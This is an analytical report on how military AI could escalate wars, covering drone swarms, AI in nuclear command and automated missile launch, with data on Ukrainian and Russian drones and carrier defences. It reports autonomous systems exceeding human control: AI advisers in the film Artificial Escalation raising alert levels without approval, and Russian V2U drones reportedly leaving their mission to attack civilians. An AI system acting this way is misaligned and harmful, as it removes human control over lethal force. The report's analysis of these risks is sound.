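# Drone swarms, AI in nuclear command and automatically launched hypersonic missiles: how military AI could escalate a war to catastrophe

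## The three scenarios and the ideas needed to judge them

Military artificial intelligence is software that does military work people used to do, such as recognising a target in an image, steering a vehicle or recommending a plan. Most of it handles logistics and training. The warnings in this report concern the uses that could turn a crisis or a limited war into a catastrophe. In *AI in military decision-making*, an essay for the Global Challenges Foundation, Garcia (2025) ranks integrating AI into nuclear command first among the long-term risks.

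Three scenarios recur in such warnings. In one, a drone swarm (many drones that coordinate and adjust their behaviour as a group) overwhelms an aircraft carrier. In another, an AI system controls nuclear weapons. In the third, a satellite's signal launches hypersonic missiles (which manoeuvre in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound) without any human decision. Each scenario is a chain of five steps rather than a single event, and the chain can break at any step.

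| Step | Swarm against a carrier | AI in control of nuclear weapons | Satellite signal and hypersonic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites, aircraft or the drones themselves find a moving ship and keep track of it | Satellites and radars report missiles in flight | A satellite registers the heat of a rocket launch |
| Assessment | Software tells the carrier from its escorts and from decoys | An AI system combines the reports and classes them as a nuclear attack | A computer classes the heat as an attack |
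| Decision | A commander orders the strike, or has given the swarm standing permission | The AI system orders a launch, or a leader approves what it recommends | No person decides; the classification triggers the launch |
| Firing | More drones arrive at once than the ship's defences can engage | Crews or automatic links carry out the order | Launchers fire the missiles |
| Other side's response | The carrier's owner retaliates, perhaps against bases on the attacker's soil | The country under attack fires its own nuclear weapons | The country under attack has minutes to guess what the missiles carry |

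The bottom row matters more than its position suggests. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across several world regions, within minutes to several years. The loss of a carrier would kill thousands, so it could lead to a catastrophe on that scale only through what the two sides did next.

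### Where the scenarios come from

The fear of automated war is older than today's AI. As Maas and colleagues recount, the American computer scientist Alan Borning asked in the late 1980s whether the computers in nuclear command could do their jobs. Soviet scholars worried about a "computer war", above all if both sides stood ready to fire on warning of an attack and put weapons in space. One of them, Boris Raushenbakh, wrote that "total computerization of any battle system is fraught with grave danger." The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, anyway. Films have added to the fear. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, mentions *WarGames* and Skynet, the murderous network of the *Terminator* films, when he introduces the subject in the 2026 ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*.

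The chapter by Maas and colleagues is the most careful attempt to sort these fears, and it treats swarms and nuclear weapons separately. The swarms it considers are mostly small anti-personnel drones used against cities. It cites an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, assuming that each drone costs $100, half of them fail and delivery doubles the total. The chapter gives a similar price, $48.5 million, for one American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads. It concludes that swarms are unlikely to reach the million-death threshold soon, partly because factories could not build enough of them. For that point it relies on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones in a decade, but the war in Ukraine has since made the forecast obsolete. It mentions ships only in passing, in connection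 with US Navy discussions in 2020 about "super swarms" of up to a million drones.

On nuclear weapons the chapter is more worried, and it lists six routes to disaster. Only one of them is the scenario in the table, where AI takes over launch or targeting decisions. The others are less direct:

- AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders believe it will, and they decide in haste.
- AI fails in a system next to nuclear command, such as the power grid.
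- AI-made falsehoods corrupt what leaders know.
- AI helps someone hack into nuclear command.
- AI makes it easier to find an enemy's missile submarines, so that striking first looks more attractive.

*Artificial Escalation*, a short film with a written backstory, combines most of these routes in one story. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and is set in October 2032. The United States and China have each added an AI adviser to their military command networks. At 2:18 a.m. US Mountain Time, a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwanese commanders pick an option from the AI's list and shoot it down. Chinese commanders respond with an experimental AI cyberweapon, which spreads further than they intended and gets into American nuclear command.

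Then, for 24 seconds, from 2:28:13 to 2:28:37, each side's software raises its alert level in response to the other's, without human approval. People start making decisions again immediately afterwards and make things worse. American officers follow the AI's advice to go to the second-highest alert level almost as if it were an order. Chinese operators accept a suggestion to move small underwater drones closer to American missile submarines, and one of these drones blows itself up beside the USS *Nebraska* and sinks it. The US president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. Taiwan fires 34 conventionally armed cruise missiles of a type that can also carry nuclear warheads. China takes this for the start of a nuclear first strike and at 3:51 a.m., 93 minutes after the drone went astray, begins to launch its remaining 376 land-based warheads.

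In this story, unlike in the *Terminator* films, AI never decides to launch a nuclear weapon, and people approve most of the fatal steps. The story was written to support limits on AI in nuclear command, and every coincidence in it makes the crisis worse (no working hotline, a recent change in Chinese doctrine, a cyberweapon that gets in by fax). It is useful as a catalogue of mechanisms, but not for estimating how likely such a catastrophe is.

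### Three kinds of escalation, and a ladder

Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, define escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one participant considers significant. Much of the danger comes from lines that only one side recognizes.

Escalation is deliberate when one side chooses to escalate. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple the British economy, knowing that this widened the war, and brought in the United States sooner than it had expected. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts on purpose but does not realise that the other will see the act as escalation. In 1950 United Nations commanders considered the chance that China would intervene in Korea, dismissed it, and sent their forces north. China found the advance intolerable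 and sent in its army. Escalation is accidental when it starts with an act nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid helped to bring on the Blitz.

The remedies also differ. Threats can deter a government that is considering deliberate escalation, but they can't prevent a navigation error or stop a government from crossing a line it hasn't noticed. Somebody has to point out that line beforehand.

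Not all writers on AI use the words this way. Maas and colleagues use "inadvertent" to mean nuclear use based on wrong information. That would include a leader who fires on a false alarm, though by RAND's definition the act looks closer to deliberate, because the leader means to fire and knows what line it crosses. Maas and colleagues also use a separate term, "catalytic escalation", for a war between two states that a third party sets off by interfering with nuclear command.

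The most famous picture of escalation is a ladder. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn laid out 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect magazine, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung 15. Kahn argued that a nuclear war might have stages, with a choice at each. He thought annihilation by accident was unlikely, but that nations might choose to escalate.

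RAND objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder." Climbing takes effort, while escalation can happen to people who are trying to avoid it. RAND prefers the image of crossing a steep ravine, where a slip takes you towards disaster at the bottom. It adds that the rungs have no agreed order, since nobody can say in advance whether an enemy will find the bombing of a city worse than poison gas on a battlefield. Most warnings about military AI are about unintended escalation. If Kahn was right that wars go nuclear by choice, those warnings lose much of their force.

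### Who decides, and what kind of machine

A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot use force until that person approves. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. *Artificial Escalation* includes all three: an operator approves the first American alert, the designers let the AI overreact on the theory that an operator can always override it, and the underwater drone destroys itself with no one watching.

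These terms describe a single step, so saying that a whole weapon "has a human in the loop" means little. A commander may, for example, approve an attack by a swarm but let the drones choose which ship each one hits.

"AI" covers at least three kinds of software, which go wrong in different ways. Fixed-rule automation follows rules written by a programmer, of the form "if these sensors report this, do that". People can read and check these rules, but they fail in situations the programmer did not foresee. Machine learning derives rules from examples, such as thousands of labelled images of ships, and becomes unreliable when conditions no longer resemble those examples. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a form of machine learning trained on huge amounts of text. They can summarise reports and propose plans on almost any subject, but their mistakes are written as fluently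 as the rest of their output.

Many warnings about "AI" and nuclear launch are really about fixed rules. Borning and Raushenbakh were writing about ordinary computer programs, and a satellite alarm wired to a launcher would need no machine learning. Even the drone that sinks the *Nebraska* combines machine learning with a fixed rule. Its learned navigation fails because nobody trained it to follow a submarine so closely. But it breaches the hull because it follows a rule to self-destruct rather than be captured, and whoever wrote that rule never thought about what might be nearby.

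### Nuclear command and the thirty minutes

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American system collects information on threats, brings it to the president with advice on possible responses, and carries the president's choice to the forces. It also has to prevent any use of nuclear weapons that the president has not authorised.

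Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Advisers may argue, but once the president has given a lawful order, their job is to pass it on and carry it out. Other nuclear states have their own arrangements, but the American one is the best documented.

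Early warning is meant to alert the president to an attack before it lands. According to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, an American infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch. Radars pick up the missiles later and can confirm the report. Officers then have to judge whether the alarm is real, because satellites can give false alarms, as a Soviet system did in 1983. Warning sooner means accepting less certainty. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, interprets the US military's own instructions as accepting some possible false warnings in regional conflicts in return for an earlier alert.

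Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. A country might do this because its missile silos are in known locations, so an attacker could destroy the missiles on the ground. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, mainly submarines.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, the attack has to be detected and assessed, and someone has to reach the president and explain the options. After the president decides, crews need about two minutes to fire land-based missiles, and the missiles need several more to get clear. A 1975 RAND report, released by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision until the missiles reach high altitude at about seven minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in nuclear weapons,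 estimates that this leaves the president two to three minutes to decide at best. The figure in a brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, is "at most twelve". The estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about how quickly everyone else does their part.

Either way, the limit applies only to a president who wants to fire before the warheads land, and no president has to. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (2021) stresses that a president can wait for the explosions and still strike back. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Critics reply that an option that disappears within minutes puts pressure on the president. One internal critique from the Carter years accepted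 that a president could decide that fast but argued that policy should never make it necessary.

### Four labels for readiness

Much of the confusion about these scenarios comes from failing to distinguish weapons in service from ideas in articles. We can use four labels to tell them apart.

A system is *fielded* if armed forces have it in service and could use it today for the job in question, like the automatic guns that dozens of navies carry as a last defence against missiles. It is *tested* if a working version has done the job in a physical trial but no unit relies on it yet. For example, American aircraft have released 103 small Perdix drones, which then arranged themselves into formations. A system is *proposed* if officials, officers or analysts have called for it, or a government has announced a plan for it, but nobody has publicly shown one that works. An AI-supported system of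 automatic nuclear retaliation has gone no further than calls from several American defence commentators. *Simulated only* describes anything that has happened only in a war game, a computer model or a piece of fiction, like the AI advisers in *Artificial Escalation*.

The label applies only to a component in a particular role, not to the next component in the chain. Infrared warning satellites, for example, are fielded as sensors, but a claim that a state has connected one directly to a launcher would need separate evidence.

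## How drone swarms work and which ones exist

News reports call almost any attack by many drones a swarm. The carrier scenario requires drones that coordinate with each other. Armed forces have used groups that coordinate to some degree in combat, but the well-documented ones are small, mostly fewer than ten drones, and in most of them a person picks the targets.

### Four meanings of "swarm"

| What is flying | Who or what picks the targets | What happens when defenders shoot one down |
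|---|---|---|
| Many remotely piloted drones | A pilot for each drone | Its pilot has to launch another |
| Many pre-programmed drones | Planners, before launch | The others keep to their routes, and its target survives unless planners assigned a spare |
| Many drones that each find their own target | Software on each drone, within limits that people set | The others carry on as before, and two may go for the same vehicle |
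| A swarm in the strict sense | People set the goal or choose the targets, and software divides the work | Another drone takes over its job |

Ukraine's strike on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 used 117 piloted drones. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) attributes its success to eighteen months of preparation, not to collective intelligence in the drones. Russia launches mass raids with Shahed-type drones, cheap one-way attack aircraft that it builds under the name Geran. These raids can involve hundreds of aircraft, including decoys that use up Ukrainian interceptors, but each aircraft generally flies a route that planners programmed in advance.

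Single drones that find their own targets are rarer. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a test in which a Swedish drone found its own target, relying on a map that a person had drawn.

Militarnyi defines a real swarm by whether the drones exchange information. A hundred drones flying fixed routes are a large salvo, however well timed. They would be much closer to a swarm if they shared data and redistributed targets after losses. The two can look alike from the ground, so footage of an attack rarely shows which it was.

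### How the drones coordinate

The usual model for a drone swarm is a flock of starlings, which has no leader. The flock's movement emerges from a few simple rules that every bird follows, as The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* explains. For a drone, the rules might be to keep a minimum distance from its neighbours, fly in roughly the same direction as they do, and leave alone any target that another drone has taken.

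The rule about targets is the simplest form of military swarming, and it isn't new. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago. Crews can fire it in salvoes, with the first missile attacking the highest-priority target, the second the next-highest, and so on.

More capable groups keep a shared map. Each drone radios its position, its condition and what its camera has detected, and the other drones add this to their own copies of the map. Software then assigns the tasks. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a system that works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission from its location, payload and chances of survival. Suppose five drones have three vehicles to hit. The software might send the nearest three and hold two back. If defenders shoot one down, its signal stops and the software can give its target to one of the two in reserve,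 without a pilot having to notice the loss or give an order.

The operator sets the goal, such as an area to search or a list of targets. *Future Dynamics of Warfare* (Bell, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a US Army War College student report, describes one person steering several drones as if they were a single machine. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, described a more ambitious use to The Cipher Brief in 2025, in which a group of drones discovers air defences on its route, sends some drones to draw their fire, and sends the rest through the gap. Mike Studeman, a retired rear admiral and former head of US naval intelligence, said in the same article that true swarms were "probably a bridge too far today" for complex operations.

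### What breaks a swarm

An enemy can jam the radio signals a swarm uses to coordinate, and the problem gets worse as the swarm grows. The Straits Times cites Ukrainian analysts who think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because mesh networks, in which each drone passes on data for the others, are hard to scale up. Five drones form 10 possible pairs, and fifty form 1,225. A mesh does not need a link for every pair, but the traffic still grows quickly.

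One way to avoid jamming is to do without radio, as Russia seems to have done with a small attack drone called the V2U. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in mid-2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had no outside communications. Without communications, however, the operator can't call the drone back.

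The V2Us may recognise one another by the markings on their wings. Bondar presents this as an inference that fits the footage. The Straits Times is more definite and says the colours set the order of attack. A red drone, for example, attacks the most important target, and if the drone behind sees it miss, that drone attacks the target instead. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

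Any drone that picks targets can misidentify them, and sharing data can spread the mistake through a swarm. If one drone marks a bus on the shared map as a troop carrier, the software may send others to hit it. Fink, the US chief executive of the drone software company Swarmer, has a commercial interest in autonomy, but he and Westlake warn that it can accelerate the consequences of bad information. Bondar describes a reported incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, formed a circle and attacked.

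The hardest failures to prevent are those that nobody planned for. In a Chinese test in 2022, a group of drones flew through a bamboo forest without a pilot steering each one. The navigation was impressive, but the obstacles didn't move and nobody was shooting at the drones. In The Cipher Brief, Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones at the American research organisation CNA, asked whether a swarm could adapt and still attack if something changed.

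### What Ukraine and Russia use

The kind of autonomy that Russia and Ukraine have both *fielded* in bulk is terminal guidance, which involves no coordination between drones. An operator picks a target on the video feed and locks on to it, and software steers the last part of the flight even if jamming cuts the link. According to The Straits Times, the American company Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of kits that can lock on to targets. In Russia, every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that initially cost about $300, has a basic form of terminal guidance. Bondar cites a report of about 2,200 launches of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone. Its software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, but cannot tell a tank from a tractor.

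Small coordinated groups are *fielded* in Ukraine too, but on a modest scale. The best known use Swarmer's software. The Cipher Brief, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used it in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. In one case, a single operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bomber drones then attacked it automatically. Groups of up to 25 have been *tested*. Fink and Westlake report that the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but these may not all have involved a swarm.

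Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, automates less. Its drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive orders to strike targets that the operator has identified. An operator with Ukraine's National Guard told The Straits Times that it worked well against massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast to stop with individual drones.

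In all these Ukrainian systems a person chooses or confirms the target. Fink told the news agency AFP, in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, that nobody could yet trust the technology to decide what counts as a valid target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukraine has made real progress with partial autonomy, but that human oversight remains critical in decisions to attack.

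Russia has probably gone further with the V2U. Planners choose the mission, but after launch the software can search for targets and select them without human approval. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon, so the V2U counts as a *fielded* drone that finds its own targets. Six or seven can fly together at different heights, and if air defences hit one, the others take evasive action and regroup. The evidence that they coordinate is their behaviour in the air, and how they do it remains uncertain.

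Russia's military claims much more. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* reports on an article in the defence ministry's journal. The article describes groups of 20 to 30 Geran drones that divided reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles among themselves in February 2026 and overloaded Ukrainian defences "by 300-400%". TASS does not explain what the percentage measures. A month after the TASS report, the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi found no public evidence that Shaheds in the big raids redistribute missions after losses, though it said some decoys may relay communications. The mass raids are *fielded*, but the swarm is so far only a claim by Russia, which would benefit from being believed.

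An earlier case gives reason to doubt such claims. Since 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted the Grom, a large drone that would command up to ten smaller ones and reassign them in flight. It was still in development in 2024. Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to Bondar's institute could not confirm any use of swarms of this type, so the idea is still only *proposed*.

### Have true swarms fought yet?

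Well-placed sources disagree about whether drone swarms are already fighting in Ukraine. Fink says Swarmer has had early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. But in May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes autonomy software for drones, called them "totally overhyped". According to Militarnyi, Ukrainian systems already show elements of real swarm behaviour, but neither side has autonomous swarms at scale.

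Much of this dispute is about what counts as a swarm. The Cipher Brief gives a common expert definition of at least three drones that act autonomously and coordinate. A scout drone with two bombers could just about meet it. People who reserve the word for hundreds of drones that can reorganise an attack by themselves would say that no swarm has been used in combat. The drones Israel used in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas rocket teams are another candidate for the first combat swarm, but it is unclear how they communicated.

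This question is often confused with whether a human approved the killing. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) examines a report that in mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, with their communications link cut and permission to attack whatever their software identified as a target. The only source is the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Ukraine has not confirmed his claim. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that piloted drones were sent afterwards to check the results, and that the toll was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

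Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones a small swarm, but its account doesn't show that they divided targets or shared information. They may have searched for targets independently. The drones in the Ukrainian groups coordinate with each other while a human chooses the targets. The Chasiv Yar drones reportedly attacked without a human choosing the targets, and they are not known to have coordinated. Of the recorded cases, the V2U comes closest to combining coordination with target selection by the drones themselves.

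Drone swarms may grow larger sooner than cautious forecasts suggest. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes on 13 March 2026 in which 300 to 400 drones attacked over a narrow front, reached targets up to 20 kilometres deep and allowed Ukrainian troops to advance quickly. According to the Straits Times, swarms may have played a role. The number of drones isn't enough to confirm this, because several hundred pilots with a good plan might have had the same effect.

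### American and Chinese programmes

Replicator, the best-known American effort, initially focused on quantity. In March 2024 it aimed to build "thousands of autonomous systems" within 18 to 24 months to counter China's military build-up, as Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* reported. The Pentagon separately hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to write prototype software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed machines. Coordination at that scale is *proposed*. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has forecast that the United States could deploy swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027.

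The American demonstrations are much smaller. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video from a programme called Swarm Forge, in which several small drones hit targets in quick succession. The operator selected the targets, and Auterion's software then carried out the attack. The company says the drones attack in order of priority and that another drone takes over automatically if one is lost. The feature is *tested*, and The Straits Times reports that it may already be in use in Ukraine.

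On 12 November 2026 the US Army staged a larger demonstration at the Grafenwöhr range in Germany, as part of an evaluation of options for future formations (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). A ground robot drove out of a shipping container and launched 18 attack drones at a practice target. The army called the attack autonomous, but Channel 24's *Американский наземный робот запустил рой из 18 дронов-камикадзе* notes that it did not disclose what the operator and the software each did. GSMinfo's *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера й запускає рій* (2026) adds that the drones may have communicated with one another or only carried out tasks prepared in advance. The launcher therefore counts as *tested*, but it is unproven that the drones worked as a swarm. GSMinfo also reports that in September the army tested a flying mothership,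 a drone that releases smaller drones in the air.

The US Air Force is working with larger drones. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that on 26 October 2026 several drones meant to fight alongside piloted jets flew as a group and practised attacking air targets beyond visual range. Shield AI, whose software flew them, did not say how many took part. In an earlier flight, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave one such drone high-level instructions, much as a commander directs a subordinate. These aircraft have been *tested* as a group, and the air force wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032.

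For China, public evidence is stronger on manufacturing than on coordination. The drones in the bamboo forest show a *tested* ability to navigate as a group, though not in combat. In November 2024 China unveiled the Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed mothership that can reportedly carry as many as 100 small drones for more than 4,000 miles. Displaying it at an air show does not prove that it can release 100 drones or that they would cooperate once released, so as a swarm carrier it is *proposed*. It is also unclear which decisions its operators would leave to software. The Cipher Brief puts China's share of the world's commercial drone production at about 70%, so China is well placed to build the drones if someone solves the coordination problem.

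### Sea drones at Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026 the United States used attack sea drones in combat for the first time. Three Corsairs, 24-foot uncrewed boats that can each carry up to 1,000 pounds, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, according to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). The boats belonged to Task Force 59, the US naval unit for uncrewed systems in the Middle East, which had begun deploying them there in late March. Ukraine had already used sea drones against Russia's navy in the Black Sea.

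US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, called the attack a success. Its video shows three boats speeding towards a raised dock that seems to hold a small submarine, and then explosions. But CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time* notes that the extent of the damage is unclear.

It is also uncertain how much the boats did autonomously. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) says they approached from different directions "under autonomous control". gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) says only that a Corsair can operate either autonomously or under remote supervision, and Central Command's announcement did not specify which mode was used. People chose the target, a fixed dock, which is far easier to find than a ship at sea. The boats could have arrived from different directions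 by following three planned routes on a schedule. The raid therefore shows that the Corsair is *fielded* as an attack boat, but it is not evidence of a swarm.

### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

The American analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2021 that armed drone swarms that choose their own targets would be weapons of mass destruction. In his view, the combination of mass harm and lack of control distinguishes such weapons from others. The harm grows with the number of drones, and once software replaces pilots, a shortage of people no longer limits that number. A big enough swarm could therefore kill tens of thousands of people, as the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. Nobody could supervise so many separate attacks, and the software cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

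An attack on the scale that Anthony Aguirre considered would be hard to carry out. He estimated the cost of causing 100,000 casualties, which would take about 200,000 drones because he assumed that half would fail. Swarmer has tested 25 together. Production is no longer the main obstacle, since Bendett says that Russia and Ukraine can make millions of drones. But an attacker would still have to launch 200,000 of them within reach of a crowded city and keep them working together, or at least out of one another's way.

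The label "weapon of mass destruction" is also open to objection, because killing large numbers of people has not been enough to qualify a weapon for it. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. American incendiary bombs killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and incendiaries still count as conventional weapons. Kallenborn can answer that the bomber crews at least knew which city they were bombing.

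Events since then have supported his point about control more than his point about scale. If the reports are right, the V2U incident with the civilians involved only seven drones, and their software chose the target. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted a few weeks later still had modems, so an operator might have been able to intervene. Later V2Us have no communications, so an operator can't. However, coordination may matter less to this danger than the word "swarm" suggests. Asked about a terrorist attack on an American target, the former army warrant officer Joey Gagnard told The Cipher Brief that "you wouldn't need very smart drones in order to do that".

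## Whether a swarm could overwhelm an aircraft carrier

A large enough drone attack could probably stop an aircraft carrier from operating for weeks or months, but sinking it would be much harder. There is no confirmed case of drones overwhelming a modern carrier. The largest American carriers displace about 100,000 tons, cost about $13 billion and carry more than 60 aircraft. They sail with escorts, mostly destroyers, whose main job is to shoot down whatever attacks the carrier. A swarm would have to find the group, reach it, get past several kinds of defence and then do enough damage to disable the carrier.

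### Finding the ship and reaching it

A carrier can move at more than 30 knots, or about 55 kilometres an hour, while a Shahed-type drone flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour. A drone launched from 800 kilometres away would need almost four and a half hours to arrive, and by then the ship could be 240 kilometres from its position at launch. The pre-programmed routes that work against cities would take the drones to empty water. They need either updated positions by radio, which the defenders can jam, or the ability to search for the ship themselves.

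An attacker also has to know where to send the drones. Asia Times, drawing on work by the analyst Felix Chang, describes what China could use besides satellites to find ships in the South China Sea. Coastal radars are the most dependable, but they reach only 200 to 250 kilometres. Other land-based radars reach much further but are less precise, because the sea and the upper atmosphere distort their signals. Listening stations can detect a ship's transmissions, but bad weather interferes with them and heavy civilian radio traffic makes it hard to single out one ship.

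Drones can get close to a carrier more easily in peacetime. On 3 February 2026, a US Navy fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the USS Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea (Toropin and Amiri, 2026, *US shoots down Iranian drone approaching aircraft carrier*). The ship was about 500 miles from Iran's southern coast, and the drone had kept coming despite American attempts to turn it away, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Warns Iran After U.S. F-35 Downs Drone Near USS Abraham Lincoln*. In a war, the fighter would probably have fired sooner.

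Distance also limits the kind of drone an attacker can use. The small drones that do much of the killing in Ukraine can mostly fly no more than a few tens of kilometres. To use thousands of them against a carrier, the attacker would have to bring ships or aircraft within that range, and the defenders would try to destroy these before they launched any drones. Drones that can cross 1,000 kilometres of sea are the size of a small aeroplane and far more expensive, so the attacker could afford fewer. Narrow waters such as the Persian Gulf suit the attacker much better, because it can hide launchers on the coast or among merchant ships.

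### The layers of defence

| Layer | How it stops a drone | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters, guided by radar aircraft | They shoot drones down with missiles far from the ships | A jet carries a handful of missiles and then has to land and rearm |
| Long-range interceptors | Escorts fire missiles at targets tens of kilometres away or further | Crews cannot normally reload the launch tubes at sea |
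| Short-range interceptors | Smaller missiles hit whatever has got through | There is little time for a second shot |
| Guns | Shells or a stream of bullets destroy the drone in the last few kilometres | Each gun deals with one target at a time |
| Jamming and decoys | Jammers cut radio links or confuse sensors, and decoys draw weapons away | A drone that steers by camera may ignore both |
| Lasers and microwaves | A laser burns one drone at a time, and a microwave beam can disable the electronics of several | Range is short and few ships have them |

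The first five layers are *fielded*. The Phalanx, the gun that most American ships carry as a last resort, can fire without a person approving each target. Lasers and microwaves attract so much interest because they don't run out of ammunition and work for as long as the ship can power and cool them. *The New Salvo War*, from the American research institute CSIS, notes that the United States has tried out microwave weapons at sea, so they count as *tested*.

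The outer layer of defence can run out of missiles quickly, as it did one night in April 2024 when Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, based on interviews with people who took part, describes three groups of four American fighters sent to intercept the drones. Eight of the jets carried eight missiles each and four carried six, a total of 88 missiles for more than 200 targets. The jets had fired everything within 20 minutes. Fresh jets took over, and the drones were so slow that pilots could let some pass, turn round and catch up with them. A ground launcher at a base in the Jordanian desert held only two interceptors. The operator had to fire both at a single drone, and reloading took about 45 minutes.

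### What it takes to disable a carrier

Navies distinguish between sinking a ship and a *mission kill*, which is damage that stops it from doing its job. Much of what a carrier needs to launch and land aircraft is exposed: the flight deck, the radars, and parked jets full of fuel. In 1967, one rocket went off by accident on the deck of USS Forrestal off Vietnam. The fire and the bombs it set off killed 134 people. The ship never came near sinking, but it needed months of repairs.

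Cowden, a retired US Navy captain, uses a rule of thumb in *Distributed Maritime Operations* to estimate how much explosive a mission kill takes. Under this "cube root rule", the number of hits by old thousand-pound bombs needed to put a ship out of action is the cube root of its displacement in thousands of tons. An 8,000-ton ship (roughly a destroyer) takes two hits, or about 1,320 pounds of modern warhead. A 100,000-ton carrier would take about 4.6 hits, or about 3,060 pounds. A Shahed-type drone typically carries around 110 pounds, so disabling a carrier would take about 28 drone hits. Wayne Hughes, the American naval officer whose model of missile combat most later analysts use, estimates in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992) that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it, which would mean roughly 55 to 110 drone hits.

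These figures are crude, and Cowden calls the number of hits probably the most controversial part of such calculations. Six bombs sank four Japanese carriers at Midway in 1942, but five kamikazes failed to sink one American destroyer, USS Laffey, at Okinawa in 1945. The rule probably overstates the ability of small drones to sink a carrier, since a hundred small explosions on a steel deck would not open a large hole below the waterline. It may understate their ability to put one out of action, because a few drones exploding among fuelled aircraft could start a fire like the one on the Forrestal.

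### The salvo equation

Hughes's model treats missile combat as an exchange of salvoes, in which each side's weapons arrive more or less together. For one side's attack the equation is:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

- A is the number of attacking units, such as ships or launchers.
- α (alpha) is the number of well-aimed weapons each of them fires.
- B is the number of defending ships.
- b₃ is the number of incoming weapons each defending ship can destroy.
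- b₁ is the number of hits it takes to put one defending ship out of action.
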